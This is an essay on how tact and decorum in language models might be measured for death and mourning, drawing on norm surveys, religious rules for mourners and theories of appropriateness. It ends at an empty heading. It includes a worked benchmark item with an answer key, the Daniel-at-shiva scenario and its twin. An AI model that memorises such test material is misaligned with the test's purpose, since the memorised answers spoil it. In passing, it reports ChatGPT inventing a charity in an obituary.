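# Measuring tact and decorum in language models: death, grief and mourning across cultures

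## What tact and decorum are, and what it means to measure them

When someone dies, people expect one another to follow rules about what to wear, when to speak, what to write to the family and how soon anyone may joke. Decorum is conduct that fits such an occasion, and tact is skill in dealing with the particular person who is grieving. Both now concern the makers of language models, because people use chatbots such as ChatGPT to draft obituaries and condolence letters and to talk about their own losses. To test how well a model shows tact and decorum, evaluators need a standard they can state beforehand.

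### A botched obituary

In September 2023 the news site MSN, which Microsoft owns, carried an obituary of the former basketball player Brandon Hunter under the headline "Brandon Hunter useless at 42". The text credited him with "67 video games" over two seasons, according to The Independent's *AI article announcing former NBA player’s death brands him ‘useless’*, and MSN took it down that week. Many readers blamed AI, but Charles Seife, a professor of journalism, argued in Scientific American's *Don’t Blame AI. Plagiarism Is Turning Digital News into Hot Garbage* that the likely cause was an "article spinner", an old kind of software that swaps words for synonyms to disguise copied text. The original headline had read "dead at 42". Microsoft had confirmed neither account when the two articles appeared.

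"67 video games" is a factual error that anyone with the player's record can correct. "Useless" is a different kind of fault, which an editor would delete without checking any facts, because the man has just died and his family may be reading.

A text can be false without being unfit for the occasion, and the reverse is also possible. Seife asked the then-current ChatGPT for its own obituary of Hunter and got clean, clichéd prose that was unlikely to offend anyone. The obituary was decorous but false: it mentioned a Brandon Hunter Foundation for underprivileged youth, and Seife found no such body in tax and charity records. *How Microsoft is making a mess of the news*, O'Sullivan and Gordon's report for CNN, describes the reverse case, which happened a few weeks later. MSN republished a Guardian article about Lilie James, a 21-year-old who had died at a school in Sydney, and invited readers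 to guess, in an AI-generated poll beside it, whether her death was murder, accident or suicide. The poll question asserted nothing, so it could not be false, but readers found it disgusting.

Whether a text is harmful is a separate question from whether it is fitting. The Guardian's chief executive wrote to Microsoft that the poll was potentially distressing for the family, and if distress counts as harm, the poll was harmful as well as unfitting. But a tasteful text can also do harm. A dignified and accurate funeral notice that prints the widow's address and the hour of the service lets burglars know where she lives and when she will probably be out.

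### Norms, etiquette, decorum and tact

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) defines norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden for various members in different situations. The differences between members matter a good deal at funerals, where somewhat different rules apply to the widow, the pallbearers and the dead man's colleagues. Etiquette is the code of polite conduct, written or unwritten, that a group has built from such rules.

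Decorum depends on the occasion. In *On Duties*, the Roman statesman Cicero borrowed a Stoic definition of orderly conduct as the science of doing the right thing at the right time. He gives the example of the poet Sophocles, who broke off from official business with Pericles to admire a handsome boy walking past. Pericles rebuked him. Cicero adds that the same remark at a trial of athletes would have deserved no rebuke, so the fault lay in the place and circumstance, not the words. Decorum also depends on the expectations of the people present, who may not share an outsider's idea of a funeral. *Britons think funerals should be joyous celebrations* (Waldersee, 2019) reports that when the polling firm YouGov asked Britons what a funeral is chiefly for, 44% chose a joyous celebration of a life and 32% a solemn occasion of mourning. A Jewish contributor to Co-op's *How the nation grieves* describes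 a service with no music and a tradition of avoiding joy throughout the mourning period, so a cheerful playlist that suits some British funerals would be out of place there.

Tact is skill in choosing what to say, how to say it and what to leave unsaid, so as not to hurt or embarrass a particular person. In a recording from the University of Kent, the literary scholar Katja Haustein says that politeness follows a code, while tact is an individual's variation on that code, meant to spare another person's intimate self. The philosopher David Heyd, in *Tact* (1995), places it between ethics and etiquette, as more than good manners but less than a full moral duty.

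A guest who wears black and stays silent through a funeral service, then asks the widow what the house is worth, has kept decorum but shown no tact. The widow's brother may have shown tact at the expense of decorum if he mutters a dirty story at the graveside because he knows she badly needs to laugh. People in similar positions can want very different things, as two relatives of patients who had died did in a Thai interview study, *Grief reaction, depression, anxiety, and coping of relatives after palliative patients’ death*. One was grateful to relatives who took her mind off the loss and talked only of good things. Another felt angry when told to "cheer up!" and wanted a hug, a hand to hold and hardly any words.

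### What people do and what they think they should do

In everyday speech "norm" can also mean whatever most people do. *Cultural Compass* (2026), a framework for detecting breaches of norms in conversations between people and AI, records both senses, but a test of manners has to keep them separate. In a OnePoll survey of Britons for the funeral firm Co-operative Funeralcare, funerals topped the list of unacceptable places to use a mobile phone, ahead of driving, according to Frost Magazine's *Mobile Etiquette*. Yet one in six people admitted to having called, texted or used social media during a funeral service, and one in ten left the ringtone on, according to Neowin's *NeoBytes :) The curious habits of mobile phone users at funerals*. The rule still stands despite these breaches, and some of the people who broke it presumably agree with it.

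Behaviour can also hide a norm completely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's account of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who hunted alone so that nobody could expect them to share the catch. An observer who counted acts of sharing would have wrongly concluded that the Ik had no rule about it. In *Consoling the Bereaved*, a study of sympathy cards, bereaved parents complain of acquaintances who turn and walk the other way when they see them. These acquaintances may likewise be avoiding a situation in which they would feel a duty to say the right thing.

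A survey can also go wrong by asking people only for their own opinion. In decorum, a norm is a group's shared expectation about what people ought or ought not to do in a situation. It persists largely because of what people believe others expect of them, which can differ greatly from what those others privately think. The same encyclopedia entry describes landlords who all said they would rent to an unmarried couple but guessed that only half of other landlords would. "Do you mind jokes at a wake?" and "Would people here mind?" are therefore different questions, and a tester has to choose between them.

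### How a language model gets its manners

Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a very large amount of text, including condolence letters, death notices, advice columns and many quarrels on internet forums. At this stage, the model learns patterns in how people behave when they write, without labels showing which behaviour anyone approved of.

Developers then train the model on approval. They show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, train a second model to predict those choices, and adjust the first model towards answers that score well. In a common variant, a language model compares the answers instead, using written principles. One stated aim of this training is harmlessness, which means the model should not cause or assist injury, abuse or other damage. *Do Agents Repair When Challenged -- or Just Reply?* (2026), a study of AI agents on a public forum, cites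 Bai and colleagues (2022) for research on harmlessness and lists "norm-aware behavior" separately.

Even when the instructions to raters don't mention decorum, a model can learn it from their choices, so the manners it learns this way are those of the raters. A rater who winces at a breezy reply to a widow, for example, will pick the other answer.

### What a test consists of

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. The scores often start with raters (often called annotators in the literature), people who label the items or mark the models' answers. For manners, researchers usually ask raters for an appropriateness rating, a number for how acceptable a behaviour is in a stated situation. The question has to include the situation, because a rating for "taking a selfie" alone would mean very little. YouGov's *Where is it acceptable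 to take a selfie?* (2017) found that two-thirds of American adults had posed for a selfie, but that almost everyone thought it unacceptable to take one at a funeral.

Researchers can ask a model the same question they ask people and compare the answers. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) did this for a range of social situations. Open-source models, which anyone can download, systematically gave higher ratings than people did for both wrongness and appropriateness. Closed models, except Anthropic's Claude, gave ratings close to people's.

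Human raters are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a model judge, a language model that scores another model's answers. This is cheap, but the judge learned what counts as tactful in much the same way as the model under test, so both could easily miss the same mistakes.

### Knowledge, recognition and conduct

A knowledge test measures whether a model can state the norm. *Cultural Compass* observes that most existing work on cultural norms uses this format or something close to it, with true-or-false statements or multiple-choice questions. A typical item would be "Do mourners at a traditional Jewish funeral play music?" Such items are easy to score, but a model can answer them correctly just by recalling a web page from its training data.

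Recognition means telling whether a described scene contains a breach. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) tested five models that accept both images and text, using scenarios about familiar rules such as not littering and knocking on a door. In some versions of each scenario, the character keeps the rule, with or without praise from bystanders. In others, the character breaks it, and the bystanders do nothing, offer gentle advice or scold. In the most elaborate version, a bystander also rebukes the other bystanders for letting the breach pass. The version in which a breach draws no reaction seems the most telling for mourning, because everyone at a funeral can notice a ringing phone without reacting to it. When bystanders scold, a model may infer the breach from the scolding alone.

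Recognition also includes understanding how a breach feels to the people nearby. *Beyond Right and Wrong* found that models tended to portray onlookers purely as critics, leaving out the shame and guilt they feel when someone close to them misbehaves. For example, a model might describe the sister of the man whose phone rang as critical of him and miss her shame.

Conduct is what the model writes when someone comes to it about a death. These replies are open-ended and have no answer key, so a rater or model judge has to mark them. The relevant norms are also less settled. According to *Cultural Compass*, earlier studies covered norms between humans and left out what people expect of an AI. Conduct also extends across a conversation. *LoSoNA* (2026) is a benchmark for adapting to local norms as a newcomer to a group conversation. *Do Agents Repair When Challenged -- or Just Reply?* points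 out that most research looks at prompts, datasets or single responses, and so misses what happens after somebody objects. If a mourner writes back "please don't say that", the model's next reply may matter more than its first.

A model can succeed at one of these and fail at another. It might answer every question about mourning customs correctly and still send a cheerful list of tips to a man whose wife died yesterday. Conversely, the ChatGPT obituary of Hunter was inoffensive because it was bland, which required no particular knowledge of customs.

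### One sentence, four mourners

Suppose a 40-year-old man has died in an accident, and a tester wants to score the message "He is in a better place", which is sent to four people.

| Mourner | Believes in an afterlife | Closeness | Time since the death |
|---|---|---|---|
| His mother | Yes | Close | Two days |
| A former colleague | Yes | Distant | One year |
| His wife | No | Close | One year |
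| A neighbour | No | Distant | Two days |

The sentence may not be safe even with the mother, who shares the belief. In *Consoling the Bereaved*, bereaved parents quoted both "Your loved one is at peace now" and "It was God's will" among the remarks they found unhelpful. The wife does not share the belief, and a year on she might hear a hint that she should be feeling better. In *Support needs, support use and perceived helpfulness of support*, people bereaved during the COVID-19 pandemic described that pressure, with platitudes at the start, then fading support and an expectation that they would soon be "over it". The wife might equally be glad that somebody still mentions him. The neighbour will probably take the sentence as a formula and think no more about it, and the colleague may wonder why it has come now.

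Before putting a number on any of this, the tester has to fix at least the following:

- Who is sending the message. A parish priest, an employer and a chatbot can use the same six words to quite different effect.
- What the sender knows. If the prompt never mentions the wife's beliefs, a bad score punishes the model for an unlucky guess, unless the tester thinks it should have asked.
- What the mourner has already said. If the mother wrote "I know he's with God", the sentence merely agrees with her.
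- Whose verdict counts: the mourner's own, that of people from her community, or that of paid raters who imagine being her.
- Which question the raters answer. "Is this acceptable?" and "Would this help?" can get different replies about the same sentence.
- What the alternative is. Silence is also a choice, and the parents who disliked the platitudes disliked it just as much when friends stopped calling.
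- How to combine the scores. Ratings of 5, 4, 1 and 2 on a five-point scale average 3, exactly as if all four had found the sentence middling.

Even then, four mourners are too few. In the table, the believers are either close and newly bereaved or distant and long bereaved, and the unbelievers have the other two combinations. If the believers like the sentence better, the tester cannot tell whether the cause is belief or the way closeness and time are combined. To separate the two, the tester needs several people in each of the eight combinations of belief, closeness and time, just to test one sentence in one country.

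People who think mourning norms can be surveyed and written down see measuring tact as a long but finite job. Those who see tact as judgement doubt that a list of norms could ever be complete. They can cite *Etiquette in the Context of Death and Dying* (Dayes, Keenan and colleagues, 2023), whose interviews found a felt "should" and "must" rather than formal rules. If bad taste is a kind of harm, a test would score how much a sentence hurts, and decorum would be part of harmlessness. Others think a machine should not offer condolences at all, however well worded. Many people voiced this view in 2023, when staff at Vanderbilt University used ChatGPT to write a consoling email after a shooting.

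## The case that mourning norms can be surveyed and written down

A newcomer to a country can learn within weeks what people there wear to funerals, mostly by asking. The answers will overlap, and the overlap is a fact about the group, much like the word order of its language. People who think testers can record mourning norms build on this observation. They propose finding out what is fitting by asking many people the same question and by looking up the rules that groups have already written down.

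### A grid of behaviours and situations

The survey method comes from the American psychologists Price and Bouffard (1974), in *Behavioral appropriateness and situational constraint as dimensions of social behavior*. They took 15 everyday acts, including talking, eating, crying, laughing and belching, from diaries that students had kept for a day. They paired each act with 15 situations, such as a class, a bus, a church and a job interview, and 52 undergraduates rated all 225 combinations from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate).

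In a grid like this, the average for one behaviour across all situations shows how acceptable it is in general. The average for one situation across all behaviours shows how much people may do there, and a low average means the situation has high "situational constraint". Constraint was high for church, the job interview and the lift, and low for a person's own room and the park. In a second study, 42 other people judged the situations directly. They described the highly constrained ones as more embarrassing and as places where people have to watch what they do.

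For decorum, the rating of a particular behavior in a particular situation matters more than the average for either. As an invented example, suppose ratings run from -2.5 to 2.5 and average 0 across the whole grid of behaviors and situations. Funerals average -1, because few behaviors are acceptable there, and crying averages -0.5, because people frown on it in most public places. Adding the two predicts -1.5 for crying at a funeral. If people actually rate it +1.5, the three-point difference is specific to that combination, and no general rule about funerals or crying would have predicted it.

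Averaging appropriateness ratings across situations can be badly misleading. In *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States now and 50 years ago* (2023), Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova asked 555 Americans to rate 37 behaviours in the 15 situations used in 1974. Averaged over all the situations, taking a selfie scored 5.44 and crying only 4.05. Anyone who applied those averages to a funeral would conclude that taking a selfie there is more appropriate than crying.

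The same study offers good evidence that such ratings reflect a society's norms and not just the views of the people who happened to answer. Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova split their sample by sex, age, education and politics, and compared how the two groups in each split ranked the behaviours. The correlations ran from .97 to .99, where 1 would be a perfect match. Because these figures concern averages over all the situations, they show that liberals and conservatives agree that shouting is generally worse than eating. They don't show whether the two groups agree about any one act in church, and neither American grid included a funeral.

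### The funeral enters the survey

In *Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures*, Gelfand, Raver, Nishii and colleagues (2011) used the grid in 33 nations and added a funeral to the situations. They wanted to compare "tight" societies, which have strong norms and tolerate little deviance, with "loose" ones. Focus groups in each nation first checked that every behaviour and situation was translatable, relevant and unambiguous, which left 12 behaviours and 15 situations. Between 2000 and 2003, 6,823 people rated all 180 combinations, including "Flirt at a funeral ceremony", on a six-point scale.

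The surveyors asked for each respondent's own impression of what is appropriate. Since a norm is a shared expectation, an average of private opinions can only stand in for it. The substitution is safest where people agree, and Gelfand and her colleagues measured agreement. Their index compares the spread of people's answers with the spread that random answers would produce. If *v* is the first variance divided by the second, the index for one situation with its 12 behaviours is

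12(1 − *v*) / [12(1 − *v*) + *v*]

The agreement index equals 1 when everyone in a nation gives the same answer and 0 when they answer at random. The average across nations was about .95 for each situation. The index rises with the number of behaviours, so a high value does not require near-unanimity. A value of .95 over 12 behaviours corresponds to a *v* of about .39, which means that individual answers on the six-point scale typically lay about one point from the national average. That is enough agreement to establish that people disapprove of flirting at a funeral, but not enough to fault a model for answering 2 where one respondent answered 1.

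The results were also stable over time. For the eight situations in both the 1974 and the later American data, the levels of constraint correlated at .92. But nationality accounted for 31% of the variance in how constrained people found everyday situations overall.

### Ninety societies

The largest survey of this kind is the Global Study of Everyday Norms, which Eriksson, Strimling, Vartanova and colleagues (2025) describe in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*. Between July 2023 and May 2024, 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 15 behaviours in 10 situations, including a funeral. The researchers kept the 12 behaviours from the 33-nation study and added resting, shouting in anger and using a mobile phone. Each participant rated a random subset of the 150 combinations. Each combination received about 5,560 ratings worldwide, with an average of 54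 per society, though some combinations received only one rating in some societies.

The researchers also showed some participants a behaviour in its situation and asked them to choose, from a set of options, the main problem a disapproving person would have with it.

| Concern | Meaning | Example from the survey | Share of variation that depends on more than the behaviour itself |
|---|---|---|---|
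| Vulgar | Coarse or indecent | Kissing in a job interview | 9% |
| Inconsiderate | Bad for other people | Laughing out loud in a library | 60% |
| Lacking sense | Pointless or bad for the person doing it | Reading a newspaper at the cinema | 79% |

People in very different societies largely agreed on which concerns applied to which behaviours. When the researchers split the societies in half by their moral values, the two halves' judgements correlated at .96 on what is vulgar, .92 on what is inconsiderate and .88 on what lacks sense.

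The last column of the table is relevant to funerals. A tester could reuse a judgement of vulgarity from another setting, since swearing is about as vulgar at a graveside as on a bus. But the tester has to ask about inconsiderateness separately for each occasion, because a laugh that is harmless at a party may hurt someone at a burial. The researchers found that inconsiderateness and lack of sense together accounted for 89% of the variation in how acceptable a behaviour is in one situation compared with others.

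The 89% figure partly reflects how the researchers asked the question. Respondents could answer that nobody would disapprove, so when more people see something wrong with a behaviour, more of them pick a concern. "Inconsiderate" is also nearly a synonym for "inappropriate". The three concerns are useful for sorting objections, but they explain less than the figure suggests. The researchers call the list incomplete and name authority and loyalty as possible additions. Both surely matter at funerals, where people care who speaks first and whether a son attended.

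### How much societies differ, and how much they have changed

*How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies*, the team's plain-language account, reports that the main finding surprised them. Acceptability ratings varied much more between different behaviours within one society than for the same behaviour across societies. A person who moves abroad will usually be right to assume that an ordinary act is as acceptable there as it is at home.

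The remaining differences follow a pattern. Societies where people give priority to care and liberty are more permissive overall than those where people give priority to loyalty, authority and purity, and this dimension accounts for 57% of the differences between societies in general permissiveness. However, the more permissive societies are relatively stricter about inconsiderate behaviour. Sweden is at the care and liberty end of the scale and Ethiopia is at the other. If the pattern holds at funerals, Swedes should be readier than Ethiopians to forgive a mourner who swears, but the gap should shrink or even reverse for a guest who takes a loud phone call.

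Because the surveyors reused the older grid, they could also measure change over 20 years. Most ratings barely changed. Of the 12 behaviours they could compare, crying changed most. Its average rating rose by 0.56 of a point on the six-point scale, and it became more acceptable in all 22 societies in the main comparison. The rating for flirting fell by 0.34 of a point, and flirting became more acceptable in only four of those societies. The rating for laughing fell by 0.19, rising in some societies and falling in others, and the rating for singing did not change. These are averages over ten situations, so they do not show that crying at funerals has become more acceptable since 2003, and people may never have objected to it there.

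The published paper shows the funeral ratings as coloured squares and plotted lines, without numbers. The worldwide chart runs from the job interview and the funeral at one end to the party and the public park at the other, apparently in order of strictness, which would make the funeral the second most constrained of the ten situations. According to a summary by IESE Business School, people almost everywhere judge arguing at a funeral inappropriate. The summary is imprecise, since it mentions a kiss on the cheek where the survey specified the mouth, but the claim about arguing fits the rest of the data. The raw ratings are public, so a tester can calculate exact figures for laughing, crying, singing or using a phone at a funeral in each society.

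### Students at the graveside

These samples were not random. In the Global Study, 55% of participants were students, 23.5% were not, and the rest did not state their status. Their average age was 27. A 22-year-old may know that flirting at a funeral is inappropriate but never have had to decide how soon after a death to call the widow.

The defence is that students seem to have picked up the same norms as everyone else. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) checked this in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, which later used the survey to test language models. In 54 societies with enough students, the students' averages correlated at .98 with those of the whole sample. Some of that agreement is automatic, because the whole sample includes the students. Better evidence comes from questions about values that the survey shared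 with nationally representative polls. For instance, the societies' averages correlated with the representative figures at .85 for belief in God and at .73 for attitudes to matters such as divorce and abortion.

This makes the survey credible on the broad differences between societies, but it doesn't show that students can speak for elderly or recently bereaved people on the finer points of mourning. That is a weakness of this sample rather than of the method, since a surveyor could recruit such people.

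A more serious limit is that the grid has only one column for all of mourning. "Cry at a funeral" covers both the widow and the undertaker, though guests would react very differently to their tears. Researchers could split the column by belief, closeness and time since the death, as with the four mourners who received the same condolence, but that would turn 15 funeral questions into 120. The grid also covers acts such as singing and eating, while people who turn to a chatbot after a death mostly need words.

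### Rules about words

Written rules are often most exact about wording. In Jewish law, the Talmud says that comforters may not speak until the mourner has spoken. This rule is based on the Book of Job, in which Job's friends sit with him in silence for seven days until he speaks. Comforters must also leave once the mourner nods to show that the visit is over. Joseph Karo included both rules in the Shulchan Aruch, his sixteenth-century code of Jewish law. Moses Isserles, who added notes on the practice of central and eastern European Jews, wrote that a visitor should not tell the mourner that nothing can be done because nobody can change God's decree. This implies that the speaker would change it if he could. Bereaved parents who dislike hearing "It was God's will" object to a similar remark for different reasons.

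Japanese etiquette includes lists of words to avoid, called *imikotoba*. In a condolence message, writers leave out doubled words such as *kasanegasane* ("repeatedly") and *tabitabi* ("often"), along with *futatabi* ("again"), because they hint that the misfortune may return. They replace blunt words for dying with the respectful *go-seikyo*. Some phrases depend on religion. The common wish for the dead person's happiness in the next world, which uses the word *meifuku*, does not suit a Christian family. Nor does it suit followers of the Jodo Shinshu school of Buddhism, who believe that the dead are reborn in the Pure Land at once and need no such wishes.

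A simple program could check a letter against the list of doubled words. It would also need to know the family's religion to apply the rule about *meifuku*. A letter that passed both checks would avoid these mistakes but could still be cold, or careless in other ways.

In Australia, the right way to refer to someone who has died can depend on what the family wants. Many Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities avoid the name and image of someone who has recently died, for a period that varies from place to place. Australian broadcasters therefore warn viewers when a programme may contain names, images or voices of people who have died, and they consult the family about naming the person. When the Yolngu musician Geoffrey Gurrumul Yunupingu died in 2017, news organisations called him Dr G. Yunupingu. His family later agreed to the use of his name and image, and the documentary *Gurrumul*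 came out in 2018. The family's decision changed whether a newsreader could say his full name, although the rule stayed the same. A test item about a case like this should give the date and the family's wishes, or reward the model for asking about them.

### Codes with a referee

The codes for British newspapers and advertisers are much vaguer, but each has a body that decides cases. The Editors' Code of Practice requires journalists to approach people in grief "with sympathy and discretion" and editors to handle publication sensitively. The Independent Press Standards Organisation now applies the code to its members, as the Press Complaints Commission did until 2014. The advertising code requires "particular care" with references to the dead, to avoid offence or distress, and the Advertising Standards Authority rules on complaints.

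The word "sensitively" is too vague for an editor to know which sentence to cut. Rulings make its meaning more specific, case by case, as court judgments do for a vague statute. In 2014 the bookmaker Paddy Power advertised bets on the murder trial of the sprinter Oscar Pistorius, who had shot dead his girlfriend, Reeva Steenkamp. It promised customers their money back "if he walks". More than 5,000 people complained. The Advertising Standards Authority upheld the complaints, finding that the advertisement was likely to cause serious or widespread offence, in part because it made light of a woman's death.

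The press ruling had the opposite outcome. In October 2009, the day before the funeral of the singer Stephen Gately, the Daily Mail published a column by Jan Moir that cast doubt on the official account of his death and linked it to his way of life as a gay man. More than 25,000 people complained, a record at the time, and so did Gately's civil partner, Andrew Cowles. The Press Complaints Commission said it was uncomfortable with the column but rejected the complaint, because it did not want to restrict a columnist's freedom to give an opinion.

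A tester could gather several hundred such rulings and ask models to predict them. The answer key would have an official source, which is rare in this field, but it would reflect more than decorum. In the Gately case, the commission had to weigh the family's grief against free expression, so its ruling of "no breach" did not mean that the column was in good taste. A model that learned decorum from the verdicts alone would conclude that the column was fine.

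### From a rule to a test item

The Jewish rule about who speaks first is precise enough to show how a tester might proceed.

1. **Copy the rule from its source.** A visitor does not speak to the mourner until the mourner has spoken.
2. **Set its limits.** It applies to visits during shiva, the seven days of mourning at home after the burial, in households that follow traditional practice. It does not cover a letter or a chat at work.
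3. **Write a scene that meets every condition without mentioning the rule.** Daniel, who is not Jewish, visits his Orthodox colleague Miriam on the third day of shiva for her father. She is sitting on a low chair and has not said anything since he came in. Daniel finds the silence awkward and asks a chatbot on his phone what to do.
4. **Write the answers.** One tells him to sit down near her and wait. The other tells him to say gently that he is sorry and ask how she is coping. The second should be a kind sentence, since a rude one would let a model find the right answer without knowing the custom.
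5. **Write a twin in which the right answer changes.** Everything is the same, except that Miriam has just said, "He always sat by that window." Now Daniel may speak, and sitting on in silence would be odd.
6. **Score the two together.** A model that always recommends silence gets one scene right and earns nothing. A model that guesses gets both right one time in four.
7. **Show both scenes to people who keep the custom.** If they disagree with the key, the tester has misread the rule or the scene, and has to rewrite the item or drop it.

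The finished item tests knowledge and recognition, but it gives little evidence of how the model would write to Miriam. To test that, the tester would give the model a message from her and have raters check whether the reply contains the remark that Isserles ruled out.

Many Jewish families don't observe the rule about silence, and at plenty of shiva houses someone greets visitors at the door and offers them food. Defenders of written rules can answer that a norm survives being broken, as when a phone rings at a funeral. But this is true only while people still expect one another to keep the rule, and after that the text describes only what earlier generations expected.

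A survey can settle which of the two is true. The tester shows Daniel's first scene to a few hundred Jewish respondents and asks each how observant they are and what other people in their community would expect Daniel to do. If observant respondents say "wait" and the others are split, the answer key is right for Miriam, whom the scene describes as Orthodox. For a colleague described only as Jewish, there would be no single right answer, and a good reply would tell Daniel about the custom and suggest that he follow the family's lead.

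## The case that tact is judgement and cannot be reduced to rules

To apply the rule "follow the family's lead", Daniel has to judge whether Miriam's silence is an invitation to sit down or a hint to go home. He can't learn this from a code of mourning, because the answer depends on her face and on how well the two of them know each other. People who regard tact as judgement think most cases are like this. In *Tact*, David Heyd describes it as a skill that involves more than knowing general rules.

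Adding more rules may not remove the need for judgement. Suppose a tester starts with the rule "Acknowledge the loss". It would suit Clara, whom Dayes and colleagues interviewed about etiquette after a death, because she always wanted others to mention her loss, even if it upset her. Faye, another interviewee, did not want messages about the death while she was at work, so the tester adds an exception for working hours. But Faye also lost a friendship because the friend never got in touch, so the exception needs a limit. Each rule applies only in some circumstances, which somebody has to recognise, and a further rule for recognising them would raise the same problem.

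### What does someone like me do here?

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) try to explain how people behave appropriately without consulting rules. They borrow an idea from the organisation theorists James March and Johan Olsen, that a person acts as if answering three questions: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does a person such as I do in a situation such as this? At a burial, the dead man's son and the undertaker are in the same situation but reach different answers about whether to weep.

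In the theory, the brain responds to a situation much as a language model continues a text. It takes in the situation, adds relevant memories and produces a likely next step, usually without deliberation. In an example from the philosopher Peter Railton, a senior academic and a junior colleague who is up for promotion chat as they cross the campus, and neither thinks to mention the promotion. They are being tactful without thinking about tact.

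Leibo and colleagues call a behaviour normative when a pattern of approval or disapproval, common among people who are mostly strangers, encourages it or discourages the alternative. They call each expression of approval or disapproval, even a frown, a sanction. Suppose a guest at a funeral is more likely to answer his phone than to let it ring. After he sees an aunt glare at another guest over a phone, he becomes more likely to let his ring than to answer it. The glare is a sanction even though it was aimed at someone else.

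Precedent keeps such patterns going. The theory's successor, *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026), defines this dependence on precedent through a thought experiment. It replaces a fraction *f* of someone's memories of what people did in a given context with memories of people doing something else. If the person follows convention, the probability that they will do the other thing rises as *f* rises. A woman who remembers black clothes at twenty funerals will wear black, but if ten of those memories showed white, she would be less sure.

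Leibo and colleagues argue that norms depend on context, are partly arbitrary and can change. One of their examples of an arbitrary norm is wearing black at funerals. Another colour could have become the custom, yet people still think badly of a guest who ignores it. A model therefore cannot work out the colour from an understanding of grief, and has to learn it from examples. Norms can also change quickly. In an experiment that Leibo and colleagues cite, a whole group switched to a minority's convention once the minority had grown to about 25%.

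A defender of surveys can accept nearly all of this. If a convention is arbitrary and can change, the sensible thing is to ask people what it is and ask again later.

### Norms that nobody can state

The theory separates explicit norms, which people can put into words, from implicit ones, which they cannot state precisely. How close to stand to someone in conversation is an implicit norm. People apply such norms "via recognition not reasoning", as US Supreme Court justice Potter Stewart did when he said of obscenity, "I know it when I see it".

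Implicit norms are harder to collect from books than through surveys, because people who share a culture mostly agree on which acts break an implicit norm, even if they can't say why. The surveys of everyday norms asked people only to judge acts, not to explain their judgements.

The surveys don't record the history between particular people. Leibo and colleagues restrict the word "norm" to conduct among strangers. They argue that past dealings can override a norm among friends and family. Two friends, for example, may trade insults that both understand as affection. One person can also change what is appropriate within a friendship, whereas changing a norm takes many people acting together. Decorum is mostly a matter of norms among strangers, while tact depends mostly on the history between people who know each other. When the widow's brother mutters a dirty story at the graveside, he relies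 on decades of knowing her.

The 2026 paper adds that people hold a newly learned explicit norm in memory and must call it to mind, while repetition builds an implicit norm into the network that produces their behaviour. When the two conflict, the implicit norm usually wins, and argument does little to shift it. The paper compares this with language models, whose behaviour developers can change more robustly by retraining than by adding instructions to a prompt. If this is right, training a model on many good and bad replies to mourners will improve its manners more than putting a page of mourning rules in its prompt. Both papers are theoretical, however, and neither tests this on condolences.

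### One model for many communities

A chatbot used worldwide has no single community whose approval it can learn from. Leibo and colleagues argue that developers should not seek one standard for every use, because the result would be a "lowest common denominator" that satisfies none of its many audiences. They imagine two apps that run on the same language model, one for technical support and one for writing comedy. A joke that suits the comedy app would be out of place in technical support, and users show which norms they expect by choosing an app. Someone who opens a general-purpose chatbot the night after a death gives no such signal.

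The chatbot also has much less information than the person writing to it. Unless the user says so, it has no information about who he is, why he is writing or whether anyone else is reading. Bland language is safest in these conditions, and ChatGPT's clichéd obituary of Brandon Hunter is an example. Leibo and colleagues suggest supplying more context, such as the user's region, social role and any holidays that day. They acknowledge that details such as age and race would also help, but carry risks of privacy violations and discrimination. Religion is important in mourning and raises the same difficulty. A model that infers a widow's faith from her surname might choose the wrong phrase.

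Their larger proposal is to decentralise. One company would build a base model and be responsible for basic safety, and communities would adapt copies to their own sense of what is fitting. A Jewish burial society could then train its copy on its own customs. This arrangement suits communities with clear boundaries better than it suits families, since a Catholic widow and her Buddhist parents-in-law may attend the same funeral and want different things from it.

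The proposal can also sound like relativism, the view that whatever a community approves of is right. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) replies that although norms differ, researchers can rigorously study how people learn them, adapt them and settle conflicts over them. This answer may be enough for a society that has to hold together, but it gives a tester no way to choose between the widow's verdict and her in-laws'.

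Leibo and colleagues also distinguish what is appropriate from what is good, pointing out that people once considered the practices of slavery appropriate. Following mourning etiquette sometimes makes someone suffer too, though on a much smaller scale.

### Etiquette as a feeling

Dayes and colleagues interviewed 11 people between April and June 2021. Four were bereaved, one was a grief professional and six were both. The felt sense of "should" and "must" throughout the interviews is close to what Leibo and colleagues call an implicit norm. The researchers partly prompted it by telling participants beforehand that they wanted to hear about "the rules" of death and bereavement.

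Much of the distress was about conversations that came too late or never happened. Laurel found organising her uncle's funeral a strain until she learned he had already written down what he wanted, and she now urges her relatives to record their choice of music and flowers. Cerys was angry with her estranged mother for dying without apologising. All six participants who had suffered from such silences later pressed other people to talk about death.

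The interviewees expected others to get in touch after a death, in a way that suited the relationship. A phone call or message was enough from most people, but close friends and family were expected to come in person if the mourner would otherwise be alone. Curiosity could be worse than awkwardness. When Clara said that her friend had been killed, some people wanted to hear about the crime and how the police had found the killer, but showed no interest in who her friend was. A list of forbidden phrases would be unlikely to include a question as ordinary as "What happened?"

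Dayes and colleagues offer flexible principles rather than "hard and fast" rules, because people and situations differ. They also warn that their findings may apply only in the West. The participants said they came from Britain, Ireland, elsewhere in Europe, Australia, America and Mexico. Eleven interviews can show that two mourners want opposite things, but not how common either wish is, even in those countries.

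### When etiquette silences grief

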